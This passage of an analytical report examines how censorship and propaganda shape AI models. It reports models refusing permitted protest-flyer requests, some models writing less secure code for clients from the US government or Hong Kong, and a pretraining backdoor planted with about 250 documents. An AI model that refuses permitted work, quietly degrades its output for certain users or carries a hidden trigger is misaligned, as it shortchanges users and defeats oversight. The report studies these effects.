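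The models' opinions support this account. The Oversight Board also asked them yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user should support a government. Llama 4 Maverick answered no whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities of a restrictive country, and nearly always cited human rights. It still refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered opinion questions about China, only one of its 31 answers (3%) was favourable. If state media had biased these models towards the Chinese government, their answers should have been more favourable. DeepSeek's models gave favourable answers about China 84% of the time for R1 and 100% for V3.2.

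Some models advised against protesting in restrictive countries. This doesn't necessarily show support for the authorities, since a model with a negative view of a government could still warn people that it arrests protesters. The word "risk" appeared in the reasoning for 133 of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in these countries (57%), compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for the freer places.

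Differences between models from the same company also point to post-training. Google presumably trained Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on similar web text, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. Different post-training could easily produce that gap. The board does not settle on a cause, but it also suggests that the more consistent behaviour comes from later training and the weaker differences from associations in the data. It warns against treating a model's stated reason as the real one, so the mention of a Thai law is only a clue.

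The two explanations also call for different remedies. Removing Thai or Chinese state media from a corpus would do little to prevent a refusal based on a true belief about the law. The praise for the Chinese government in a model's Chinese answers would largely remain even if the model were taught to write protest flyers.

Board co-chair Paolo Carozza told Engadget (*The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*) that the results looked like "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". The effect on a user may well be the same as censorship, but the study found no evidence that any government had asked for it. The wording of the flyer request may also have made the models more cautious. It began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, which implied that the flyer would be handed out in Bangkok or Riyadh. The board is worried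 about demonstrators in Brisbane, but none of its requests placed the protest there. Repeating the test with a protest in Brisbane would show whether the models were applying Thai law to Australians or responding to a risk to people in Thailand.

### How developers have responded

The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the board's study, according to Fortune (2026). No developer appears to have replied publicly and in detail to that study or the one by Waight and colleagues, so the companies' positions have to be inferred from their general policies, most of which predate both studies.

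Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and its models often declined to give the Oversight Board a yes-or-no opinion. xAI says it aims to "maximize" user control, which is consistent with Grok writing every flyer. According to the board, Google has announced no comparable effort for Gemini. Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude both mention human rights. But all six companies in the test also tell users not to break local laws, and none of these policies settles what a model should do when a local law violates human rights.

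The board wants developers to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a law or company policy has shaped an answer. It points out that social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country that bans it. A chatbot company could similarly apply Thai restrictions only to users in Thailand. This would work for restrictions that a company adds deliberately, but not for unintended caution that a model picked up in training.

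Waight and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the gap between languages more directly, by translating questions behind the scenes or doing much more fine-tuning across languages. If a company translated every Chinese question into English and the answer back into Chinese, its users would get much the same account of China in both languages. The researchers warn that this would remove a visible symptom but leave the state's influence on the training data in place. Outsiders would also no longer be able to use the gap to detect that influence.

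## What censorship costs in capability, and what open data repairs

Censorship makes it harder for a state to train software that recognises dissent, and text from abroad repairs only part of the damage. There is little sign that censorship makes Chinese models much worse at mathematics or programming, but it may have side effects. Some Chinese models answer questions about politics in Estonia or Mongolia with Chinese slogans, and three companies report that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt names certain clients.

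### Yang's experiment on detecting dissent

Software that finds forbidden posts usually learns from examples labelled as allowed or forbidden, and repression makes forbidden examples scarce. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents said they censored themselves to some degree. Common reasons were to avoid deletion, account suspension or a police summons. The figure would include people who rarely censor themselves, so it doesn't show how much text is missing.

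Eddie Yang, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on the two-way flow of data, tested what this shortage does to the software. He started with 10 million posts from Weibo. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023), a blog post by the writer Cory Doctorow, they came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. Yang could therefore treat them as roughly what people write when they feel free to speak. He also had a working model from a Chinese social media company that scores how politically sensitive a post is. The experiment ran roughly like this:

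1. Score every post with the company's model, to find out which ones a censor would object to.
2. Simulate repression by changing the collection as if the authors of those posts had kept quiet or pretended to agree with the government.
3. Train censorship software on the altered collection and measure how well it finds sensitive posts.
4. Repeat this with more repression, with a crisis in which people stop hiding their views, with extra domestic posts, and with Chinese-language posts from Twitter.

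Accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell further in the simulated crisis. Adding more domestic posts hardly helped. Adding the Twitter posts improved accuracy significantly, but Pluralistic reports that it stayed far below the same model's accuracy with the full, uncensored collection.

Yang's 2023 abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, and Yang's 2025 conference abstract report the same pattern but give no percentages, so readers can't tell from them whether the Twitter posts restored a tenth of the lost accuracy or half of it. The paper has since passed peer review, and Purdue University, where Yang teaches, lists it as forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

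A hypothetical example shows why collecting more domestic posts helps so little. Suppose one post in 100 would call for a protest, but fear stops 99 of every 100 people who would write one. A million posts then contain about 100 such calls instead of 10,000. Collecting ten times as many posts raises the number to 1,000, but the people who still post are probably those who disguise their meaning best, so the training data still contains very few plain calls to protest. When a crisis comes and thousands of people write plainly, the software has to classify wording that was rare in its training data.

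The experiment has some weaknesses. Chinese users could not discuss the virus entirely freely in early 2020. That January, police had reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about it. If the posts Yang used were already somewhat guarded, his results probably understate the damage. His labels also came from software. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) examined a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. If the model Yang used has a similar gap, high accuracy in his experiment means matching labels that human censors would often reject.

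Censors who use large language models may now need few labelled examples from Weibo, because the models learn about protests and dissidents during pretraining, mostly from foreign text. Most of the Chinese chatbots that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested could reliably distinguish criticism from organising. The test requests were in plain language, which is much easier to classify than Weibo posts full of puns. But the results suggest that open text can help a censor through pretraining, which Yang's Twitter test did not measure, as well as through a collection of tweets.

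### Coded speech

Law objects that posts from abroad may not resemble the coded speech on Weibo. Law also points out that a government could not easily pay foreigners to produce the missing examples, since they would need to know Chinese internet culture well. Crooked Timber praises the experiment but concedes that people abroad have different conversations from the ones people in China would have without censorship.

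The objection is strongest in ordinary times, when people have a reason to disguise what they write. In a crisis they drop the disguise, so plain posts from abroad should be closer to what they say. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the government cannot collect their coded language. This would give censors fewer coded examples but more plain ones, which may be what their software lacks most in a crisis.

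In November 2022, demonstrators protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which no collection of text would have done much to help software detect. Partly because of cases like this, platforms still employ human reviewers. Law describes how software scans everything and reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. When detection is poor, the state therefore has to pay for reviewers and also misses posts. Jennifer Pan told Truex that nobody knows whether AI will make information control more efficient overall, because the same models also produce much more material for censors to sort.

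### Over-blocking and missed threats

Detection software gives each post or person a score, and even with a perfect supply of training text, a censor would have to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. To miss fewer opponents, the state must lower that threshold and flag more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

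Much of their case rests on how rare real opponents are. Let p be the share of people who are real threats, and suppose the software judges a fraction a of both threats and innocent people correctly. The share of its alarms that are right is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

In their example, software that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It finds all or nearly all of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only one alarm in 1,000 is right. The table compares this with more accurate software and with an invented case in which a censor scans posts, one in 100 of which is forbidden.

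| Per million scanned | Accuracy | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 10 of them threats | 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| People, 10 of them threats | 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Posts, 10,000 of them forbidden | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Posts, 10,000 of them forbidden | 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a threshold must always be chosen, but fewer errors make the choice much easier. In both cases, the more accurate software raises a tenth as many false alarms. The choice is also easier for deleting posts than for arresting people, because forbidden posts are more common than revolutionaries and a wrongly deleted post causes less anger than a wrongful arrest. A censor would therefore still benefit from open data that makes a classifier more accurate.

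Their other reasons are that citizens change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and that local officials adjust the numbers to please their superiors. Their main example is the Health Code, the pandemic system that gave people in China a green, yellow or red status. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. This shows that officials can abuse a control system, but it is weak evidence about prediction, because the software had not misclassified the depositors as infected.

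Detection software can also be useful to a state without matching human censors' decisions. Cao and colleagues conclude that the commercial system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information at scale. Facial recognition avoids most of the data problem because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. In an earlier paper also titled *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that unrest in China increased government demand for facial recognition, and that this demand led the companies supplying it to innovate more. In his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, Eddie Yang finds that authoritarian politics can enhance AI's usefulness for repression as well as constrain it.

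### Whether missing political text weakens a model generally

Most people use language models for work that has nothing to do with dissent. The argument that censorship must weaken them at this work too needs four premises:

1. Censorship removes a substantial amount of text from the training corpus.
2. The missing text teaches general skills, such as weighing conflicting evidence, as well as facts about politics.
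3. The remaining text does not teach those skills as well.
4. The loss is large enough to affect the finished model noticeably.

The first premise holds for Chinese-language writing about politics but probably not for a whole training corpus. BAAI's bilingual corpus is mostly English, and the Chinese standards leave most foreign text in place.

The second premise is plausible, since an investigative report or a court argument shows a reader how to get from evidence to a conclusion. But the argument also needs the third premise, which looks weak. A model can learn the same skill from reports on corruption in France, chemistry papers or programmers' arguments about a bug. Yang and Roberts's comparison of encyclopedias also suggests that the third premise is weak, since their best headline classifier was about as accurate with the censored encyclopedia as with the uncensored one. However, the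 censored encyclopedia was much larger, which could have made up for some loss of quality.

The performance of Chinese models, at least in mathematics and programming, is evidence against the fourth premise. According to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis, DeepSeek-R1 put Chinese models at the global frontier early that year. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested R1 for its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and found that the model's code was often as good as that of other leading models. By late 2026 the best American models were some months ahead, but the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

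A gap of a few months cannot be attributed to censorship without accounting for other differences between the two countries. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, which should hold their models back. The Lowy Institute notes that these companies have compensated by using chips more efficiently or using more chips of lower quality. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes much lower training costs to distillation and efficient designs, and notes that Chinese developers can absorb large research costs. These advantages should help their models.

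Suppose Chinese models are six months behind. Limited access to chips might have set them back nine months and distillation might have recovered three, with no effect from censorship. The gap would also be six months if chips had set them back five months and censorship four, with distillation again recovering three. Good results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence against a crippling effect from censorship, but only weak evidence against a small one.

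Mathematics and programming are also the subjects in which censorship is least likely to weaken a model. A computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can improve a model by rewarding correct answers, however little it has read about politics. Any loss is more likely to affect history, law or political analysis. Researchers could look for it by training one small model on an open corpus and another on the same corpus without the text a Chinese filter would remove, then giving both the same ordinary tests. To isolate the effect of the missing subjects, they would have to replace the removed text with an equal amount of other text of similar quality.

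### Spillovers into answers about other countries

Post-training can make a model less useful even where its knowledge is intact. In July 2026, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) published a single-author study that tested this on Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5. The author asked each model the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions covered subjects from food and geography to protests and political opposition.

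Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the country asked about. A score of 2 meant that such material had substantially replaced the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely mentioned the country and sounded like official Chinese rhetoric. The table shows how often each model's answers scored at least 2 on the ten most sensitive subjects, excluding questions about Taiwan as a country.

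| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with a sentence about Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. A shortage of text about Australia cannot explain that answer. GLM-5 usually answered when asked in English but usually failed when asked in Mandarin, so it probably had much of the relevant information.

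Outside political subjects, the damage was small. All four models gave clear answers about food, geography, history, education and most economic and technological topics. Taiwan was an exception, with 81% of the four models' answers about it scoring at least 2. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS reasonably attributes the spillovers to Chinese regulation, but Qwen's low score in Mandarin shows that a company can comply with the same rules and avoid most of the spillovers. The test also has technical limits. The author asked each model each question only once in each language, and a competitor's model scored the answers. He reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. No other team appears to have repeated the test.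 It was inspired by a narrower report from Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found Chinese propaganda in DeepSeek's answers about Estonian security.

### Less secure code for certain clients

Three companies have tested whether political words in a prompt change the quality of the code a model writes. All three sell security or AI services, so they gain when customers worry about Chinese models.

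CrowdStrike ran the first of these tests in 2025, asking DeepSeek-R1 and several other models to write code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that R1's code was vulnerable in about 19% of neutral tests. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2%. The headline finding, that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%", is a relative increase. In the Tibetan case, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate.

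In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that works for the U.S. government, ran a related test with more than 2,800 trials. It covered four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the U.S. government, and that one of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. Claude showed no such pattern, but one American model is too few for a firm comparison.

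Hirundo's October 2026 test of a small Qwen3-Coder model varied the prompt the least, changing only the sentence that said who the code was for. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes how the company repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, with user accounts and private text storage. Hirundo then ran the finished programs and attacked them with standard tools.

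| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Neutral prompt, then a system in Tibet | 19% of code vulnerable, then 27.2% with severe flaws |
| Booz Allen, four Chinese models | User who seems to work for the US government | More vulnerabilities from three of the four |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Chinese, then American defence contractor | 59%, then 70% of programs exploitable |
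| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Neutral client, then Hong Kong pro-democracy group | About a third, then nearly half leaked all users' private data |

Even when the prompt told the model to write secure code, 74% of the programs it wrote for the American contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% of those for the neutral client. Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

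But Hirundo picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a sample of only 11. The largest of several differences is often partly due to luck, and a second test usually finds a smaller one. The American and Hong Kong clients were also deliberately extreme cases. As of 1 November 2026, no outside team had replicated the result.

Booz Allen and Hirundo tested different models with different prompts, so their results do not replicate CrowdStrike's finding. Together, the three tests make it more likely that some Chinese models react to the client's identity, but they do not establish how large the effect is in ordinary work or whether it extends to clients such as a hospital in Denmark.

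Hirundo acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone put the gap into the model on purpose. An accident seems easier to explain in the Tibetan and Hong Kong cases, because post-training that teaches a model to avoid certain names might also make it less careful in tasks where those names appear. This explanation fits the American contractor less well, because American defence companies are not a forbidden subject in China. Text missing from the training data is an unlikely cause in any of these cases, because the same model wrote safer code when the prompt named a different client.

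Hirundo's extra training, meant to remove political censorship, made the original gaps statistically insignificant. The company takes this as proof that the cause lay in the model's weights. But in one of the other comparisons, the modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. A better control would name an unusual but apolitical client, such as a beekeepers' association, to check whether any unexpected detail makes the code worse.

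### The "stability tax"

*Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (IANS, 2026) summarises an East Asia Forum article which argues that China's AI ambitions are subject to a "stability tax". According to the article, electric cars and batteries work equally well under censorship, but a language model's value lies in open-ended conversation, which the government wants to control. The article treats this tax as unavoidable.

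Chinese companies certainly have some compliance costs, and their customers get worse answers on political subjects, but neither fact shows a loss of general ability. The article itself says DeepSeek-R1 outperformed Western competitors in mathematics and coding. That is a slight overstatement, since R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1 in DeepSeek's own tests, but those results do not suggest that censorship greatly weakened its reasoning.

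The article's better evidence concerns trust. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, and estimated downloads of its app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. The second figure covers only six months, so the annual rate fell by about 59%. Censorship is only one possible reason for the bans and the decline. The governments had concerns about security and privacy, excitement over R1 had faded, and competitors had released new models.

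Foreign programmers seem to mind the censorship much less. The article acknowledges that developers often choose Chinese open models because they perform comparably at a lower cost, and Help Net Security reports the same about American programmers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reaches a similar conclusion about users worldwide. A programmer who wants a faster database query has little reason to care how the model answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. If censorship puts these models at a disadvantage, it does so mostly in products that need political trust or honest political answers, such as a news assistant or a tool for diplomats.

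### Model collapse

Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, argues in an opinion piece for the defence news site C4ISRNET that model collapse will come sooner in China than elsewhere. Model collapse is the decline that can occur when successive generations of models learn from machine-made text. Each model slightly exaggerates the common patterns in its training text and loses some of the rare ones, and the next model learns from the result. Buccino says that fresh human writing is the only defence, and that the Great Firewall cuts China off from it.

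He is wrong about the firewall in an important respect, because Chinese developers train on foreign archives in bulk despite it. He also writes that Chinese training data contains no criticism of the government, which is hard to reconcile with the suppressed facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered from Qwen. He offers no measurements of a decline.

Machine-made text does not always harm the models trained on it. The worst declines occur when each model is trained mainly on its predecessor's output, which developers can avoid by keeping their old human text and adding selected machine text to it. Distillation depends on machine-made text. The risk is greater when the text is repetitive, which may be why the Chinese documents that Yu and colleagues generated helped so little.

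A narrower claim is more plausible. If people in China write less in public and Chinese platforms fill up with machine-generated posts, developers will have less recent human writing about life in China, and foreign archives cannot fully replace it. The first signs would probably be outdated slang and poor knowledge of recent local events, in foreign models as well as Chinese ones, since both are trained on the public Chinese web. Researchers could test for this by asking successive versions of Qwen and GPT about small-town news from the year before each model's training data ends.

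## Deliberate influence through text, datasets and models

Text from Chinese state media makes American models describe Beijing more favourably in Chinese, but nobody has shown that its writers intended this. In an influence operation, a state, or people working for it, deliberately tries to change what an audience believes. A state can attempt this through AI by publishing text for chatbots to find, or by giving away datasets and models. Russia has probably tried planting text. China openly promotes its datasets and models abroad, for commercial as well as political reasons.

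### Intent and effect

Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that Waight and colleagues suspect the slant they measured comes from how companies train models, not from direct manipulation, but fear that states will later exploit those training practices.

Some propaganda also reaches chatbots by accident. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads fabricated stories so widely that they eventually turn up in search results. A chatbot that searches the web may then repeat them, although they were probably written for people. Lawfare contrasts this with "LLM grooming", in which the operators target the chatbots themselves.

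A false answer misinforms the user whether or not the influence was deliberate, but intent matters more for the remedy. An operator who is targeting chatbots will probably change its wording if OpenAI changes a filter, while a newspaper in Hunan will not.

Outsiders can rarely prove intent. A website with thousands of articles and hardly any readers might exist to influence chatbots, to climb search rankings, or to impress whoever pays for it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

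### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of grooming is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and use the names of Ukrainian regions in their addresses. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than at human readers.

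Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. A typical Common Crawl release has more than two billion pages, so even if one release included every article, they would make up less than 0.2% of it. The real share is probably much lower, because the crawler favours well-connected sites and developers remove many duplicates. The network would therefore struggle to change what a model learns in pretraining about a subject as widely covered as the war in Ukraine.

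The network has a better chance of influencing chatbots that search the web. Such a chatbot may read only a handful of pages before it answers, so one page that closely matches the question can be enough.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven of them cited the network's articles directly.

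Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure the following month. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The false answers and the Pravda citations mostly came from different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda citations. So most of the false answers did not visibly rely on a Pravda page. They may have come from other websites or from Gemini's training data.

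The researchers took five questions from NewsGuard's report. They wrote another five to match obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia, and three about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. NewsGuard's questions drew 14 Pravda citations, the obscure ones drew 20, and those about debunked claims drew none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

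This is good evidence about when chatbots cite the network's pages, but weaker evidence that nobody is grooming chatbots. The researchers assumed that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of questions. But an operator who understands search engines would concentrate on questions that few others have written about, since its pages would face the least competition there. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void, for example by inventing an event that no newspaper could have covered.

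The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test asks 13 questions many times, which shows how consistent the chatbots are but covers very few claims.

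A newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), included a comparison that both of these lacked. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and asked six chatbots about each claim twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

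| Test | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | On claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13, each asked eight times per chatbot | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Claude only | 45 on claims from the Pravda network | 3 answers (7%) gave false information |
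| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 30 on claims from Russia, China and Iran | About three quarters of answers debunked the claim |

The remaining quarter in NPR's test includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, repeated a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, and credited it to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such report. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

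NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting a failure only when nothing challenged the false claim. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries did not debunk most of the claims they addressed. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is probably true, and that many of the failed answers included useful context and links.

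These results suggest that switching from a search engine to a chatbot does not, on average, expose people to more foreign propaganda, at least in English. They do not show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because the questions were different. Claude seems to have got worse. NewsGuard reported in 2026 that Claude had presented a fabricated *Le Point* report as real, and called Claude's results a departure from its earlier performance. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

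Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that supports the data-void explanation. He found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Newspapers that block crawlers may therefore help propagandists.

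### What happens when the search results come from one state

Retrieval adds documents to a model's input without changing the model. In a common design, software converts the user's question into a list of numbers and finds the documents with the most similar lists. A propagandist's page can affect answers within hours of publication, but only until better pages outrank it.

Li and colleagues tested the effect with WorldStateMedia, their collection of articles from state and public media. They asked the model 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belonged to. The questions were in English and the languages of the countries concerned. Some versions of the test gave the model articles from only one country's media, so a question in Russian retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. Other versions searched the media of all the claimants together.

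The researchers measured bias as the relative gap between languages in how often the answers matched Wikipedia. If answers in the language of the country that controls a territory matched Wikipedia 80% of the time, and answers in the rival claimants' languages matched 40% of the time, the gap would be 100%. With articles from only one country's English-language media, the gap exceeded 100% for two of the four models. The same country's articles in its own language had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues suggest that governments may write more polemically for foreigners, and that English text may also influence models more easily.

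Pooling all the claimants' media made answers more consistent between languages, but it also reduced their agreement with Wikipedia the most. Giving a model every side's propaganda does not necessarily make its answers more neutral.

Retrieving state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings, raised it in 2 and made no difference in 6. When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings. That comparison favours Wikipedia, which was both the source and the standard for judging answers, so the language gaps are better evidence. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less influenced by state media.

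An ordinary search engine would rarely return only one government's articles. It might come close for a question in Turkmen, or for an English question that only one side has written about. WorldStateMedia contains 215,984 distinct English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most subjects connected with Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements the researchers extracted. But real search results would also include private newspapers.

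### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could implant a hidden trigger during pretraining, a phrase that made the model write gibberish when it appeared in a prompt. The number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more text. Diluting the planted text in a huge corpus therefore does not protect a model.

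The result with 250 planted documents does not show that 250 articles could turn a chatbot against Ukraine. The trigger phrase appeared practically nowhere else, so the planted documents supplied all the evidence about what should follow it. An article about Crimea competes with a great many others. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the smallest number of scripted articles tested was 6,400, and the model was trained on them last, when they were likely to have the most effect. A trigger also works only when someone types it, whereas a propagandist wants to influence answers to ordinary questions.

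The result is more worrying for obscure subjects. If only 20 web pages mention a small laboratory in Armenia, 250 false ones could dominate what a model learns about it. This would be a data void in the training corpus rather than in search results. The scenario seems plausible, but the researchers tested whether models would produce gibberish, not false claims, and later training might weaken the effect.

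### China's datasets for foreign developers

China's approach to datasets is much more open. Early in 2026 its National Data Administration published a plan to make the country a data powerhouse by the end of 2028. According to Pierson and Wang, the plan calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles, and for sharing datasets worldwide. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, China promised the dozens of developing countries attending data to help them build their own systems.

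Most of these fields have little to do with politics. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated research academy, presents the plan as part of a competition over high-quality data as well as models and computing power. Analysts told Pierson and Wang that China also wants to attract more users to its AI and catch up with the United States in training data.

The political aim is clearer in WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), the largest of the Chinese datasets that Pierson and Wang describe as free to foreign developers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built it to agree with "mainstream Chinese values". It covers subjects from medicine and sport to history and current events, and is available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese as well as Chinese.

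China argues that datasets dominated by English misrepresent it and that it is correcting this imbalance. In 2023, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT in Chinese. It described the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States and mixed up two classic novels written two centuries apart. The researchers also complained of "biased commentary about China" and noted that ChatGPT did not evade political questions.

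The complaint about errors has merit. English-dominated training distorts answers about other countries, as when American models gave the American vaccination schedule to people asking in other languages. More good Chinese text would help reduce mistakes like the one about Yao. The complaint about political questions is different, since answering them is a fault only by the standards of Chinese regulators. WanJuan could both help with factual errors and spread official views, and a developer who wants its medical texts may not check its history texts.

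WanJuan may have few users outside China. The Shanghai laboratory used an early version to train its own InternLM models. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Pierson and Wang that the datasets could attract users in developing countries, where Chinese models are already popular. But their article names no foreign developer who has trained a model on WanJuan. Downloads would be weak evidence of such use, since many people download datasets only to inspect them.

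Any influence would probably be greatest in languages with little other text. WanJuan's Thai and Vietnamese text could make up a larger share of a small developer's corpus than its Arabic or Russian text, because the web has more Arabic and Russian text. Nobody appears to have measured whether training on WanJuan changes a model's political answers. Waight and colleagues found that training on scripted news does, but WanJuan is a much broader collection.

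Whether WanJuan counts as an influence operation depends on how much secrecy matters. Its creators state its values, so a developer who reads the description knows what they are getting, but the people who later use the developer's chatbot do not. Brandon Stewart, who worked with Waight, told Pierson and Wang that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message".

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have spread widely, and there is no sign that Chinese datasets have spread nearly as far. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. That month, 63% of new modified models there were based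 on Chinese models.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people read a Chinese model's political answers. A company may download a model repeatedly without using it, or download it once and serve a million customers. Many of the modified models are probably hobbyists' experiments. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* gives the more concrete case of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools that drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Cursor's users mostly ask for code, so they would seldom see the model's political answers.

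Meinhardt and colleagues find that government support played a substantial part in the spread of these models, but that developers also release models openly to gain credibility and because their competitors do. Their models repeat official positions abroad mainly because the companies built them to be acceptable in China. The spread therefore does not look like a plan to export propaganda, although Beijing may welcome the effect.

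In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards after Japanese companies had adapted them for the Japanese market. This was an early assessment of one market, but the result is unsurprising because an adapted model keeps most of what the original learned unless the company deliberately trains it out.

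### Whether distillation passes on censorship

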